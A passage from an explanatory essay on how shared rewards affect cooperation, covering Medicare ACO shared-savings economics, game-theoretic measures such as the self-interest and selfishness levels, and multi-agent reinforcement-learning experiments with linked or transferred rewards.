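| Net saving to Medicare | $207 | $155 | $17 |

The payments are almost the same, so the disagreement is over how much of the measured saving was real. Medicare paid out about 60 per cent of the measured saving in 2023, so it saved money overall only if more than 60 per cent was real. Khullar and colleagues' estimates imply that between 62 and 89 per cent was. In 2025, the ACOs received about two thirds of the measured saving, so a larger part had to be real for Medicare to save money. Raising a hospital's share gives it more reason to prevent admissions, but also means that an overgenerous benchmark costs the payer more.

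Khullar and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, Medicare saved between $4.3 billion and $13.4 billion after paying bonuses. Ryan and Markovitz (2023), in *Estimated Savings From the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, had concluded that the programme lost between $775 million and $2.1 billion from 2013 to 2021. One version of their calculation, which put the programme close to breaking even, assumed that physician groups saved $253 per patient each year and groups with hospitals saved $49. About 68 per cent of patients were in groups with hospitals, so the average saving was about $114, slightly less than the average bonus of $123.

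Ryan and Markovitz also counted an indirect cost. Medicare bases its payments to Medicare Advantage plans on its spending in the traditional programme, including the bonuses to ACOs, so a bonus that exceeds the real saving also raises payments to these private plans. They had originally assumed that the bonuses did not affect those payments, and reported an overall saving of more than $4 billion. Ryan (2024), in *Notice of Retraction and Replacement*, explains that someone from MedPAC pointed out the mistake, and the journal replaced the paper.

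The two studies disagree mainly because Ryan and Markovitz applied estimates from the programme's early years to the whole period. Khullar and colleagues used a newer study that followed ACOs until 2019 and found that savings grew with experience, from 1.2–1.9 per cent of spending in an ACO's third year to 3.5–4.8 per cent in its sixth. McWilliams and colleagues' earlier results also show savings growing over time, so the newer estimate is more convincing. But Khullar and colleagues had to assume that the pattern continued after 2019, and they left out the cost of running the programme and the effect on private plans. Medicare has probably saved some money, though less than the official figures.

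### When success lowers the target

An ACO that saves money can reduce its own future bonuses, because Medicare calculates a new benchmark from recent spending when the ACO's agreement ends. Economists call this ratcheting. An ACO that cut spending from $10,000 to $9,500 per patient would get a new benchmark of about $9,500, ignoring inflation, and would have to cut spending again to earn another bonus.

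Ratcheting can push a hospital's share of the savings below its threshold. Suppose a hospital has a 50 per cent share and can prevent one admission a year over two five-year agreements. It receives 5,000 a year during the first agreement and nothing during the second. Over the ten years it receives 25,000 of the 100,000 saved, a share of 25 per cent, and loses 40,000 in margin. The hospital would do best to prevent admissions during the first agreement, for a net gain of 5,000, and then stop.

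Medicare has tried to soften this by adding part of an ACO's past savings back to its new benchmark. If it adds back half, the hospital in the example receives 2,500 a year during the second agreement, still less than the 4,000 it loses. Even a 75 per cent share would bring only 3,750.

Since 2017, Medicare has also based part of the benchmark on average spending in the region, which an ACO's own savings hardly affect. But this can reward ACOs whose costs were already low. Suppose the regional average is $10,000 per patient and Medicare gives it the same weight as the ACO's own history. An ACO whose patients have always cost $9,000 gets a benchmark of $9,500, and a 50 per cent share of the difference brings it $250 per patient even if it changes nothing. An ACO whose patients cost $11,000 gets a benchmark of $10,500 and must save $500 per patient before it earns anything. Khullar and colleagues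 think regional benchmarks are one reason why Medicare's net savings were relatively low after 2019.

The rules for 2027 are meant to provide more predictable targets and larger shares of savings for some ACOs. Payerchin (2026), in *Accountable care groups welcome final 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*, reports that groups representing ACOs welcomed the changes but still had questions about the benchmarks.

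### Joining, leaving and choosing patients

Because the programme is voluntary, if Medicare made the benchmarks stricter, the ACOs that expected to lose money would leave and the ones with generous benchmarks would stay. In the Pioneer programme, an early Medicare experiment with ACOs that accepted more financial risk, 24 of the 32 participants had withdrawn by the end, according to KFF, though some moved to other ACO programmes. Ryan and Markovitz also describe the difficulty of setting terms generous enough to attract providers and strict enough to save money.

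One-sided contracts attract providers, but they can cost Medicare money by rewarding savings that arise by chance. Suppose an ACO changes nothing, and by luck its spending is $200 per patient below the benchmark in half of all years and $200 above it in the rest. With a 50 per cent share, it receives $100 per patient in the good years and owes nothing in the bad ones, so Medicare loses an average of $50 per patient each year. Medicare can reduce this loss by requiring a minimum saving before it pays a bonus. A two-sided contract can remove the loss, because the ACO would owe $100 per patient in the bad years.

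In practice, ACOs rarely owe Medicare anything. In 2024, 16 of the 476 ACOs had to pay for overspending, a total of $20 million, while Medicare paid $4.1 billion in bonuses. Most ACOs may be saving money, but this would also happen if the benchmarks were too high or if ACOs left before they had to pay.

A benchmark based on past spending also favours providers that have been wasteful. In a study reported by AJMC, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn that the programme could become "a revolving door for inefficient ACOs that only marginally improve". But wasteful providers have the most to cut. McWilliams and colleagues note that ACOs with higher initial spending have reduced it more than others, so it may be worth paying to attract them.

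An ACO could also meet its target by changing which patients count. McWilliams and colleagues describe how a doctor who treats patients both in an office and in a nursing facility could bill for the nursing facility visits under a different taxpayer number. Medicare would then assign many of the sickest patients to someone else, but the ACO's benchmark would still include the cost of similar patients from earlier years. An ACO could also invite healthy people who rarely see a doctor to get a check-up, which would add them to its average.

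McWilliams and colleagues looked for this kind of selection up to 2015 and found no sign of it. Sick patients did leave ACOs, but a comparison with patients of other practices showed that these departures were misleading evidence of selection. The estimated savings also held up when the researchers kept each ACO's original doctors or original patients in the analysis, even if they later left. Ryan and Markovitz are less convinced, because other studies that accounted for departures found smaller savings.

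The ACOs in McWilliams and colleagues' study had little reason to drop expensive practices, because Medicare lowered the benchmark when they did. With regional benchmarks, an ACO can now gain by recruiting practices that are cheap for their region, even if those practices provide the same care as before.

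## Measuring how much overlap is enough

A hospital that loses 4,000 on each admission it prevents will cooperate with the payer once it receives 40 per cent of the 10,000 saving. This is easy to work out because only the hospital has a decision to make. When several agents affect one another, it is harder to work out how much of each other's gains they need in order to cooperate. Game theorists have proposed two measures of this that can be calculated exactly for small games. A third measure is how similarly agents rank the possible outcomes. This is closer to the everyday meaning of overlap but a poor guide to whether agents will cooperate.

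### How much of its reward an agent can keep

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider agents that sign a contract before they play. Each agent keeps a fraction k of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level of a game is the largest k at which cooperating is still every agent's best choice, whatever the others do. A high level means that agents need to share only a little of what they earn.

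In the sharing game with a stake of 0.5, an agent that acts pays 6 and gets back 5. Its own payoff therefore changes by −1 and the other agent's by +5. Under the contract, the agent bears only k of its own loss and collects 1 − k of the other's gain, so acting changes its final payoff by

−k + 5(1 − k) = 5 − 6k

which is positive when k is below 5/6. The agents need to exchange only slightly more than a sixth of their rewards. Both then act and earn 4, and their payments to each other cancel out.

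The contract leaves each agent's stake at half of the benefit, because each gives away as much of its own half as it receives of the other's. But an agent that acts now bears only 5 of the cost of 6, and the other agent bears the rest. This is close to Olson's remedy, in which members share the costs of a collective good as they share its benefits.

The hospital could use the same kind of contract. It would be enough for the payer to give the hospital about 29 per cent of the saving and bear about 29 per cent of the hospital's lost margin. The hospital would then receive 2,857 of the saving and bear 2,857 of the loss. Medicare shares its savings with hospitals but doesn't share their lost income, so it has to offer them a larger part of the savings.

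Such a contract works only if the agents can transfer their rewards, something enforces the agreement, and the agents want to sign. Willis and colleagues give the example of chicken, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate and does best by choosing the opposite of the other. In their version, both players earn 3 under the contract, but a player who is sure that the other will cooperate anyway can earn 4 by refusing to cooperate, and so has no reason to sign.

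### How much an agent must care about the total

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask how much agents would have to care about everyone's combined payoff. They add w times this total to each agent's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest w at which an outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium.

In the sharing game at a stake of 0.5, acting lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 4. The agent is willing to act when −1 + 4w is at least zero, so the selfishness level is 1/4. In general, Apt and Schäfer divide an agent's gain from abandoning the group's best outcome by the group's resulting loss, and take the largest such ratio.

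With two agents, this is the same answer as before in different units. At w = 1/4, an agent counts its own payoff 1.25 times and the other's 0.25 times, a ratio of five to one. An agent that keeps 5/6 of its own reward and receives 1/6 of the other's weighs the two rewards in the same ratio.

The two measures diverge in larger groups. Suppose there are eleven agents, and the 5 units that an act gives to others are split equally among the other ten. The total still rises by 4, so the selfishness level is still 1/4. But each agent can now keep at most a third of its reward, because the agent that acted gets back only a tenth of what each beneficiary gives away. With 101 agents, each could keep less than 5 per cent.

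An agent can care about any number of others without giving up any of its own reward, but a reward that it gives to one agent can't also go to another. The selfishness level is therefore more useful to someone writing a program's objective, and the self-interest level to firms that have to pay each other.

Agents can keep more of their reward if they choose whom to share it with. Suppose the agents form a ring and the whole benefit of 5 goes to one neighbour. If each agent shares its reward only with the neighbour whose actions help it, everyone can keep 5/6, however large the ring is. Willis and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the best such arrangement for any game that meets their definition of a social dilemma. But it has to check every combination of the other agents' choices, so a game with 20 agents involves more than 10 million conditions.

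### Why a good equilibrium may not be enough

Apt and Schäfer's test is easier to pass because it requires only that the best outcome be one of the equilibria. In the earlier stag hunt, both agents contributing is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero even though agents who doubt each other will refuse to contribute.

Willis and colleagues' measure doesn't cover that game, because it requires every cooperative act to raise the total reward, and an agent that contributes alone wastes its contribution. Sharing rewards would still help. If each agent keeps a fraction k of its reward and gives the rest to its partner, the confidence it needs that its partner will contribute falls from 0.6 to 0.6k. Two agents that pool their rewards and split them equally would need to be only 30 per cent confident.

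In some games, a bad equilibrium remains however much the agents care about the total. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The best outcome is for both to name 100, but each could then gain 1 by naming 99. Each player has the same reason to undercut at every matching number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

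The selfishness level is 1/2, because when both players name 100, switching to 99 gains a player 1 and lowers the total by 2. With that much weight on the total, both naming 100 becomes an equilibrium, but both naming 2 is also one. If one player switches from 2 to a higher number, that player loses 2 and the other gains 2. The total stays at 4, so no amount of weight on it gives either player a reason to switch first.

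The selfishness level can also make a problem look worse than it is. Apt and Schäfer analyse a shared resource, such as a fishery, in which each user's payoff is the fraction it takes multiplied by the fraction left unused. Two users maximise their total payoff by taking a quarter each. If one of them takes 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024, while the total falls by only 0.0001. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, so no finite weight on the total is enough to deter every increase, and the selfishness level is infinite.

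But the users can come close to the best possible total without taking exactly the optimal amount. If they care only about themselves, they take a third each and produce 89 per cent of that total. If they also give the total a weight of 1, they take two sevenths each and produce 98 per cent. Partial overlap brings most of the benefit when agents can adjust their behaviour by degrees, as Olson's ruler could with his spending.

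### Faithful agents and poor results

Both measures take each agent's own payoff as given. But an agent that acts for someone else, its principal, may also misjudge what the principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal leaves all its decisions to its own agent. It separates control (how well each agent serves its principal) from cooperation (how well the agents do together). It divides each into alignment and capability, and measures all four components on a scale from 0 to 1.

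| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How similarly an agent and its principal rank outcomes | How close an agent comes to its best reply to the others |
| Cooperation | How similarly the agents rank outcomes | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close |

Principals can have perfect control of their agents and still get a bad result. Suppose two principals each receive 0.95 if both agents cooperate and 0.05 if both refuse. If only one agent refuses, its principal receives 1 and the other receives nothing. An agent that serves its principal perfectly will refuse no matter what the other agent does, so both principals receive 0.05. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this form to prove that principals with faithful agents can still lose almost everything they could have gained.

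Collective alignment, in the lower left of the table, comes closest to a direct measure of overlap. For the sharing game at a stake of 0.5, the calculation starts with the first agent's payoffs, which are 4 when both agents act, −1 when only it acts, 5 when only the other acts, and 0 when neither acts. Subtracting their average of 2 gives 2, −3, 3 and −2. The same steps give the second agent 2, 3, −3 and −2 for the same four outcomes. Averaging the two lists gives 2, 0, 0 and −2, which represents the pair's interests.

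Each agent's list differs from the pair's by 3 in two places, a distance of √18. Dividing by the size of the agent's own list, √26, gives 0.83, and subtracting this from 1 gives a collective alignment of 0.17. Sourbut and colleagues use this way of centring and scaling the payoffs in their experiments, though they allow others. When agents have payoffs of different sizes, the agents with more to gain or lose count for more.

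The next table compares the measures as both agents' stakes rise.

| Stake | Most an agent can keep | Weight needed on the total | Collective alignment | Do self-interested agents act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 1.25 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.25 | 0.17 | No |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0 | 0.29 | Indifferent |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 0.29 | Yes |

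The first two measures identify the threshold at 0.6. They also show progress below it, because the agents need less additional sharing as the stake grows. Collective alignment does neither reliably. It peaks at a stake of 0.8, where each act benefits both agents equally, and falls back to 0.29 at a stake of 1. At that point, each agent has a strong private reason to act but is indifferent to what the other does, so their preferences are unrelated.

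High collective alignment does not guarantee cooperation either. In the traveller's dilemma, it is about 0.9 because the players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, yet self-interested players receive 2 each instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues use a similar game to prove that collective alignment can approach 1 while the principals lose nearly everything.

Their limits on the principals' losses help explain why. They define regret as the amount by which the principals' average payoff falls short of the best achievable. The regret can't exceed the sum of a loss from misaligned agents, a loss from agents' mistakes, a loss from failing to cooperate, and a correction for agents that weigh the principals' interests unequally. If the agents serve their principals perfectly and weigh them equally, only the loss from failing to cooperate remains:

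regret ≤ (1 − C) × (best average − average in the worst equilibrium)

where C is the agents' collective capability. In the sharing game at a stake of 0.5, the best average is 4 and the equilibrium gives 0. If C is zero, the regret can be as high as 4, which is what happens when both agents refuse. If C is 0.75, the regret is at most 1.

Collective alignment appears in a separate limit on the difference between the best achievable average and what the principals would receive if each could have its favourite outcome at once. In the sharing game, each would most like to receive 5, and the best they can achieve together is 4. Collective alignment therefore shows how much the parties may have to compromise, but not whether they will. Collective capability reflects whether they did, but it describes how well the agents did by whatever means, so it can't predict whether they will cooperate.

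The correction for unequal weights matters even when agents are faithful and cooperate perfectly. Suppose two agents must choose between one outcome worth 10 to the first principal and nothing to the second, and another worth 4 to each. If the second agent's program records payoffs in units a third of the size, its principal's 4 becomes 12. The agents will then compare totals of 10 and 16 and choose the second outcome, although its true total is 8 and the first outcome's is 10.

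### When concern for others makes things worse

Apt and Schäfer prove that if one weight on the total payoff makes a best outcome an equilibrium, every larger weight does too. More concern for others can still do harm, though, because it can also turn bad outcomes into equilibria.

The clearest results come from congestion games, in which agents choose among roads or other resources that become slower as more agents use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, model partial altruism by giving an agent's own cost a weight of 1 − a and the total cost a weight of a. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. According to *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, when delays rise linearly with traffic and all agents are equally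 altruistic, the price of anarchy can be as high as

(5 + 4a)/(2 + a)

This is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 when a is 0.5, and 3 for agents that care only about the total.

For example, suppose two drivers each live beside a different road to town. Either road takes 20 minutes with one car on it and 40 minutes with two. Driving to the other driver's nearby road adds 30 minutes. Each driver's own nearby road is faster whatever the other driver does, so two selfish drivers take separate roads and each arrives in 20 minutes.

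Now suppose that both drivers care only about their total time, and that each habitually takes the far road. Each trip takes 50 minutes. A driver who switched to the nearby road would save 10 minutes, but would share it with the other driver, whose trip would take 20 minutes longer. So neither switches, although each would save 30 minutes if they switched together. A selfish driver would have switched, and the other would then have had good reason to switch too. In this example, taking the far roads becomes an equilibrium once a reaches 0.5. The selfishness level stays at zero, because taking the nearby roads is always an equilibrium too.

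These results concern the worst equilibrium, so they don't show that altruistic agents usually do worse. Altruism helps in some congestion games. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* studies games where each agent chooses one resource from the same set, and each is either completely selfish or completely altruistic. As the altruistic fraction rises from 0 to 1, the upper bound on the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1. In these games, whenever an arrangement isn't optimal, some agent can improve the total by switching resources alone. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes a similar improvement in games with infinitely many drivers, each adding negligible traffic.

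The danger is greatest when an improvement requires several agents to change at once. Joint training can remove this danger, though a shared objective doesn't. The method Lazri and colleagues used on MAFE-Health compares whole teams, so it could replace both drivers' habits in one step.

### What someone would need to know

All of these measures require knowing the payoffs, and small errors in them can change the results a great deal. If each act in the sharing game produced a benefit of 8 instead of 10, an agent with a stake of 0.5 would lose 2 by acting and the other would gain 4. The weight needed on the total would rise from 1/4 to 1, and the most an agent could keep would fall from 83 to 67 per cent. An error of 20 per cent in the benefit is plausible, since researchers still disagree about how much of Medicare's measured savings was real.

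Researchers can avoid the problem in simulations because they choose the payoffs. Pant and Yu supply exact payoff formulas for their test environments, four of which they calibrated to real relationships, including Samsung and Sony's joint production of LCD panels. Outside simulations, researchers would have to infer the measures from behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues tried this on randomly generated games and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Estimating capability requires judging how well the agents could have done, which is hard when they never reached some of the possible outcomes.

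The total also includes only the agents in the game, or their principals. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the "best" outcome is therefore their highest combined profit, which they reach by charging their customers more. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is infinite for this game, which seems to leave little hope for cooperation between the firms, but that cooperation would hurt their customers.

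Finally, these measures describe what agents would choose if they understood the game, but agents that learn by trial and error don't understand it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the self-interest level to games with many steps, where agents must learn whole policies. Even in the one-step sharing game, the minimum amount of sharing may be too little for an agent that is still learning. If each agent keeps 80 per cent of its reward, acting raises its final payoff by only 0.2, while the other agent's decision to act raises it by 3.8. An agent that learns from its own payoffs could easily miss the effect of its own choice among the much larger effects of the other's. If each keeps 50 per cent, both effects are 2, and the agent has a much better chance of learning that acting raises its payoff.

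## Learning agents with and without a share in each other's rewards

The agents in MAFE-Health all trained on one objective, so the simulation couldn't show whether overlapping interests lead separate learners to cooperate. Other researchers have tested this more directly by giving each agent its own reward, letting it improve its own policy, and then linking the agents' rewards or adding something else that might help them cooperate. Linked rewards often seem to help. But separate learners can miss a cooperative policy that would benefit them all, and giving agents a larger share in the common result doesn't always improve that result.

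### Why separate learners miss cooperation that pays

In independent learning, an agent tries an action, compares the reward with what it usually gets, and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the reward was higher. It has no description of the game or of the other agents' goals.

In the earlier stag hunt, where a contribution is wasted unless the partner matches it, an agent gains from contributing only if its partner contributes more than 60 per cent of the time. Agents that start by acting at random contribute half the time, so each loses 1 on average when it contributes. Each agent therefore learns to contribute less often, which makes contributing even less worthwhile for its partner, until both stop. They would have gained 4 each if both had kept contributing.

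Sharing rewards can reverse this drift. If each agent keeps 80 per cent of its reward and gives its partner the rest, the threshold falls from 60 to 48 per cent. The same agents that start out choosing at random now gain slightly by contributing, so they learn to contribute more often and end up cooperating.

Another difficulty is that the partner is learning too. In the unshared stag hunt, contributing is worth 1 on average when the partner contributes 70 per cent of the time, but −1 when that falls to 50 per cent. An agent can therefore be acting on out-of-date experience. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) describe this problem as one of the two main obstacles to learning in games with mixed motives. The other is that such games usually have many equilibria, some of them very bad.

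Delay also discourages cooperation. Suppose an agent that repairs a shared machine loses 1 unit of reward now and gains 2 units twenty steps later. If the agent values a reward 5 per cent less for each step of delay, the 2 units are worth 0.72 to it now, so it won't do the repair. A more patient agent would, but it still has to work out which of its last twenty actions produced the reward.

A reward that many agents share makes this even harder. If a hospital ward learns from a score for the whole hospital, it may do everything right and the score may still fall because of a road accident. The shared score gives the ward a reason to care about the other departments, but it also makes the effect of the ward's own actions harder to see.

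### Hospital departments with linked rewards

In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) gave each department of a simulated hospital its own learning agent. They based the flow of patients on about 60,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records, and raised arrivals by a quarter to put the hospital under strain. An agent could speed up discharges by 0, 5, 10 or 15 per cent. It could also admit only some of the patients sent to its department, or none.

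Each department's reward had three parts. The first was its own score, which fell when patients queued, when more than 85 per cent of its beds were full, or when it hurried patients out. The second was 0.9 times the average score of the neighbouring departments, with which it exchanged patients. The third rose when total delay across the hospital fell.

The second part should discourage a department from shortening its own queue by pushing patients onto a neighbour, but it may be too weak. If the first two parts count equally, a department that moves ten patients from its own queue to its only neighbour's gains 10 and loses 9. A department with two neighbours loses only 4.5 by moving ten patients to one of them, because the reward averages the neighbours' scores. Departments with more neighbours therefore have more reason to pass patients on.

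Zhang and colleagues compared these linked departments with independent ones. The independent departments' rewards did not include their neighbours' scores, and these departments also received no messages about their neighbours' recent behaviour. A trained policy gives each action a probability. The researchers tested each group both with agents drawing actions at random using those probabilities and with agents always taking the most likely action. The table shows the total delay in hours over 4,000 hours of simulated time.

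| | Actions drawn at random | Likeliest action every time |
|---|---|---|
| Linked departments | 2,081 | 3,974 |
| Independent departments | 2,790 | 463,039 |

With no intervention, the delay was 117,478 hours. A simple rule that let departments speed up discharges cut it to 43,149 hours without learning or communication.

The linked departments did better in both tests, but the size of their advantage depended greatly on the test. The independent departments produced almost four times as much delay as no intervention when agents always took the most likely action. When agents sampled their actions at random, the linked departments' advantage was only about 700 hours, not much more than the reported spread of either result.

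The random test may also reveal little about learning. In that test, both groups sped up discharges by an average of 7.5 per cent, the same as if they had picked among the four speeds at random. This may be because the training method was designed to encourage varied choices. The linked departments' delay was almost twice as long when they always took their preferred action, so randomness even helped them. A comparison with untrained agents would show how much the training contributed.

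We also can't tell whether the linked rewards or the messages prevented the collapse. In a separate set of runs, removing only the messages raised the delay from 2,835 to 3,025 hours, a small change compared with the spread of around 900 hours. This suggests the messages weren't essential, at least in those runs. But Zhang and colleagues never removed only the neighbours' scores, so we can't measure the effect of overlap on its own.

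Removing the departments' power to limit admissions had a much larger effect, raising the delay to 226,231 hours. A department can shorten its queue by admitting fewer people, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many patients the departments held back or sent elsewhere. If the delay figure left out some of those patients' waiting time, the hospital would look more efficient than it was.

### Workers with a common bonus

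An earlier experiment shows that agents may fail to cooperate even when their rewards already overlap. *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* (He, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) describes a simulated firm whose workers share in its success but also want more for themselves. Each worker repeatedly chooses among three actions. "Self" benefits only the worker, "group" adds only to a reward that everyone receives, and "balance" does some of each.

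If more workers choose self than group, the firm's financial health drops one level on a five-level scale. If more choose group, it rises. Everyone incurs a penalty when the firm reaches the lowest level. Everyone also receives a bonus equal to a fixed fraction of the previous period's total reward. A worker who helps the firm therefore gives up an immediate reward but gains from it later.

With two workers, the best policy is for both to support the group while the firm is weak or in middling health, choose balance when it is strong, and help themselves when it is at its strongest. This policy is worth 226.9 in total, compared with 198 for always choosing balance and 132 for always supporting the group, according to the paper's table.

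In a test with four workers, independent learners settled on a policy worse than the best one. Learners with an extra component for predicting their colleagues' actions found the best policy within about 20,000 episodes. The component starts with five simple descriptions of how a colleague might behave and adjusts its confidence in each based on what it observes. None of the five was exactly right, but in the two-worker game the component correctly predicted the other worker's action in about 89 per cent of episodes.

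The workers' stakes in the firm were the same with and without this component, so the plain learners failed because they needed better information about one another, not because their interests overlapped too little. The method remained reliable when workers misread a colleague's action up to 30 per cent of the time, but failed completely when they misread it more than half the time.

### Households that take turns

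Independent learners still have trouble in newer experiments. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, studied software that decides when to run household appliances. Electricity costs more when many households use it at once, so all households can gain by spreading out their demand. The researchers used Australian data to simulate 130 test days and compared independent learners with the best schedule a central planner could calculate. With six households, the learners' highest cost was more than double the planner's.

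In a small example of the difficulty, two households each want to run an appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. If both do so, each pays $500. If one waits ten hours, each pays only $250 for electricity, but the household that waits also suffers an inconvenience it values at $300. Its total cost is $550, so neither wants to wait, even though their combined cost would fall from $1,000 to $800 if one did.

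A little reward sharing would be enough here. If each household passed on a sixth of its gains and losses to the other, the one that waited would bear about $42 of its own $50 loss and receive about $42 of the other's $250 gain, so it would break even. With any more sharing, it would prefer to wait. Taking turns would also work, since each household would pay $550 one day and $250 the next, an average of $400.

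Perera and colleagues encouraged households to take turns without sharing rewards. During training, their software receives a bonus when it has chosen a schedule that isn't the cheapest for its own household, its household's costs are below their recent average, and the other households' costs are also below average. The software therefore gets no bonus for sacrifices that other households don't return. It can check all these conditions from prices and total demand, so nobody has to reveal when they want to do their laundry.

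The bonus isn't money, and the household never receives it. In the learning experiments, when the conditions held, training weighted the bonus at 99 per cent and the household's actual costs at 1 per cent. The software is therefore temporarily trained towards a different goal from its owner's, in the hope that the owner will end up with lower costs.

In small tests with the bonus, two households with one appliance each learned to take turns, and two with two appliances each became more likely to find the better of two equilibria. Perera and colleagues didn't train larger groups with the bonus, but they studied a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through two populations. In one version, waiting for a cheaper time costs a household 1.5 units, compared with 1 for each household if neither waits. When the chance of another round was about even, populations without the bonus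 mostly failed to cooperate, while those with it learned to take turns, which reduced average costs by about 25 per cent.

But the savings can be very unequal. At those odds, the household that waits first reduces its expected cost by less than 1 per cent, because its own turn to go first may never come, while its partner saves 49 per cent. When the chance of another round is 95 per cent, the first household saves 23 per cent and its partner 27 per cent. Households with the bonus are more likely to wait first, so neighbours without it can free ride on them. Adopters are still slightly better off than if nobody cooperated, so they have some reason to buy the software, but they have more reason to let their neighbours buy it first.

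### How much weight the total should get

Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) varied how much one agent cared about the common result in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. The principal, like an employer, has its own interests. It does none of the work but offers two workers of different skill a contract that sets what share of their output they can keep. The workers lose some reward whenever they act, and they can refuse the contract.

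The contract moves wealth between the principal and the workers, and it changes the total only by affecting whether and how hard the workers work. The principal's reward is the output it keeps plus the workers' total output multiplied by a weight. When the weight is zero, the principal seeks only profit.

In the Coin Game, the workers collect coins on a grid, and each earns more from coins of its own colour. A longer version of the paper, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), adds Gather-Trade-Build, in which workers gather materials and either sell them or build houses. The table shows the three parties' total wealth, after subtracting the workers' costs, and the wealth of the poorest party.

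| Game | Weight on output | Total wealth | Poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 0 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Coin Game | 1 | 28.6 | 0.9 |
| Coin Game | 9 | 34.4 | 5.9 |
| Coin Game | 12 | 43.0 | 6.9 |
| Coin Game | 15 | 21.2 | 5.7 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | 0 | 134.5 | 17.7 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | 1 | 172.3 | 35.2 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | 10 | 189.9 | 31.5 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | 100 | 146.3 | 6.3 |

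A principal that sought only profit offered such poor contracts that work in the Coin Game almost stopped. Giving some weight to output raised the total considerably, but in both games the total was lower at the highest weight than at a moderate one.

The drop is surprising because a principal rewarded almost entirely for output should let the workers keep nearly everything. Workers who kept everything produced a total of 44.6 in the Coin Game, more than twice the 21.2 at a weight of 15. The principal therefore probably failed to learn a good contract. A larger weight makes its rewards larger and more variable, which can disrupt training. Tłuczek and colleagues describe this method as unstable and averaged each result over only five training runs, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

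A principal that always gave the workers two thirds of their output did as well as one with the best of these weights, with a total of 45.5 in the Coin Game and 180.7 in Gather-Trade-Build. In the Coin Game, every principal with a weight on output led to a lower total than having no principal, so the weight only reduced the harm the principal caused.

Tłuczek and colleagues preferred to penalise the principal for unequal wealth among the three parties. In the Coin Game, the penalty matched the total of 45.5 and raised the poorest party's wealth to 14.7. In Gather-Trade-Build, a small penalty produced a total of 306.4, by far the highest, though results varied widely between runs. A penalty ten times larger reduced the total to 152.3, less than the workers produced without a principal.

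Full sharing, which gives every agent the group's average reward, can also produce a high total without mutual gain. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, discuss Cleanup, a game in which agents earn rewards by picking apples that grow only if somebody cleans up waste. Suppose two of five agents always clean and the other three collect 100 apples each. The average is 60 apples per agent, the same as if they had all taken turns. Agents that learn from the average therefore have no reason to prefer taking turns, and two of them may clean forever without collecting an apple.

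Kim and Sycara let each agent calculate two possible changes to its policy, one to raise its own reward and one to raise the agents' average reward. If the two changes don't conflict, the agent combines them. If they do, it takes the change that favours whichever reward is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other. An agent stuck with the cleaning would therefore look for ways to collect more apples without reducing the average. They report that this method produced higher total rewards than competing methods while keeping individual rewards fair.

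They also prove that a small enough change of this kind reduces neither the agent's own reward nor the average. The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once. Even if two agents both follow the method, one agent's change might raise its own reward by 10 and reduce the other's by 5, which would still raise the average.

### Transfers that keep up with changing payoffs

Any fixed amount of sharing may stop working when the payoffs change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it receives −3 and the other receives 0. In an earlier method, agents encourage cooperation by exchanging tokens of a fixed value, which has to be at least 1 in this game. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten,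 a token worth 1 is no longer enough, even though the agents face essentially the same choice.

Their own method, DRIVE, bases the transfer on the difference between the agents' rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the result, which changes both agents' rewards. Suppose one agent refuses to cooperate and receives 0, while its partner has been receiving −3. The difference is −3, so DRIVE lowers the refuser's reward to −3 and raises its partner's to 0. Refusing now earns −3 against a partner that cooperates, while cooperating earns −1. Multiplying the payoffs by ten also multiplies the transfer by ten.

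Altmann and colleagues prove that this gives agents a private reason to cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma, but not that they will always learn to. In their experiments, agents kept cooperating in more complicated games when the rewards changed, while agents trained with existing methods did not.

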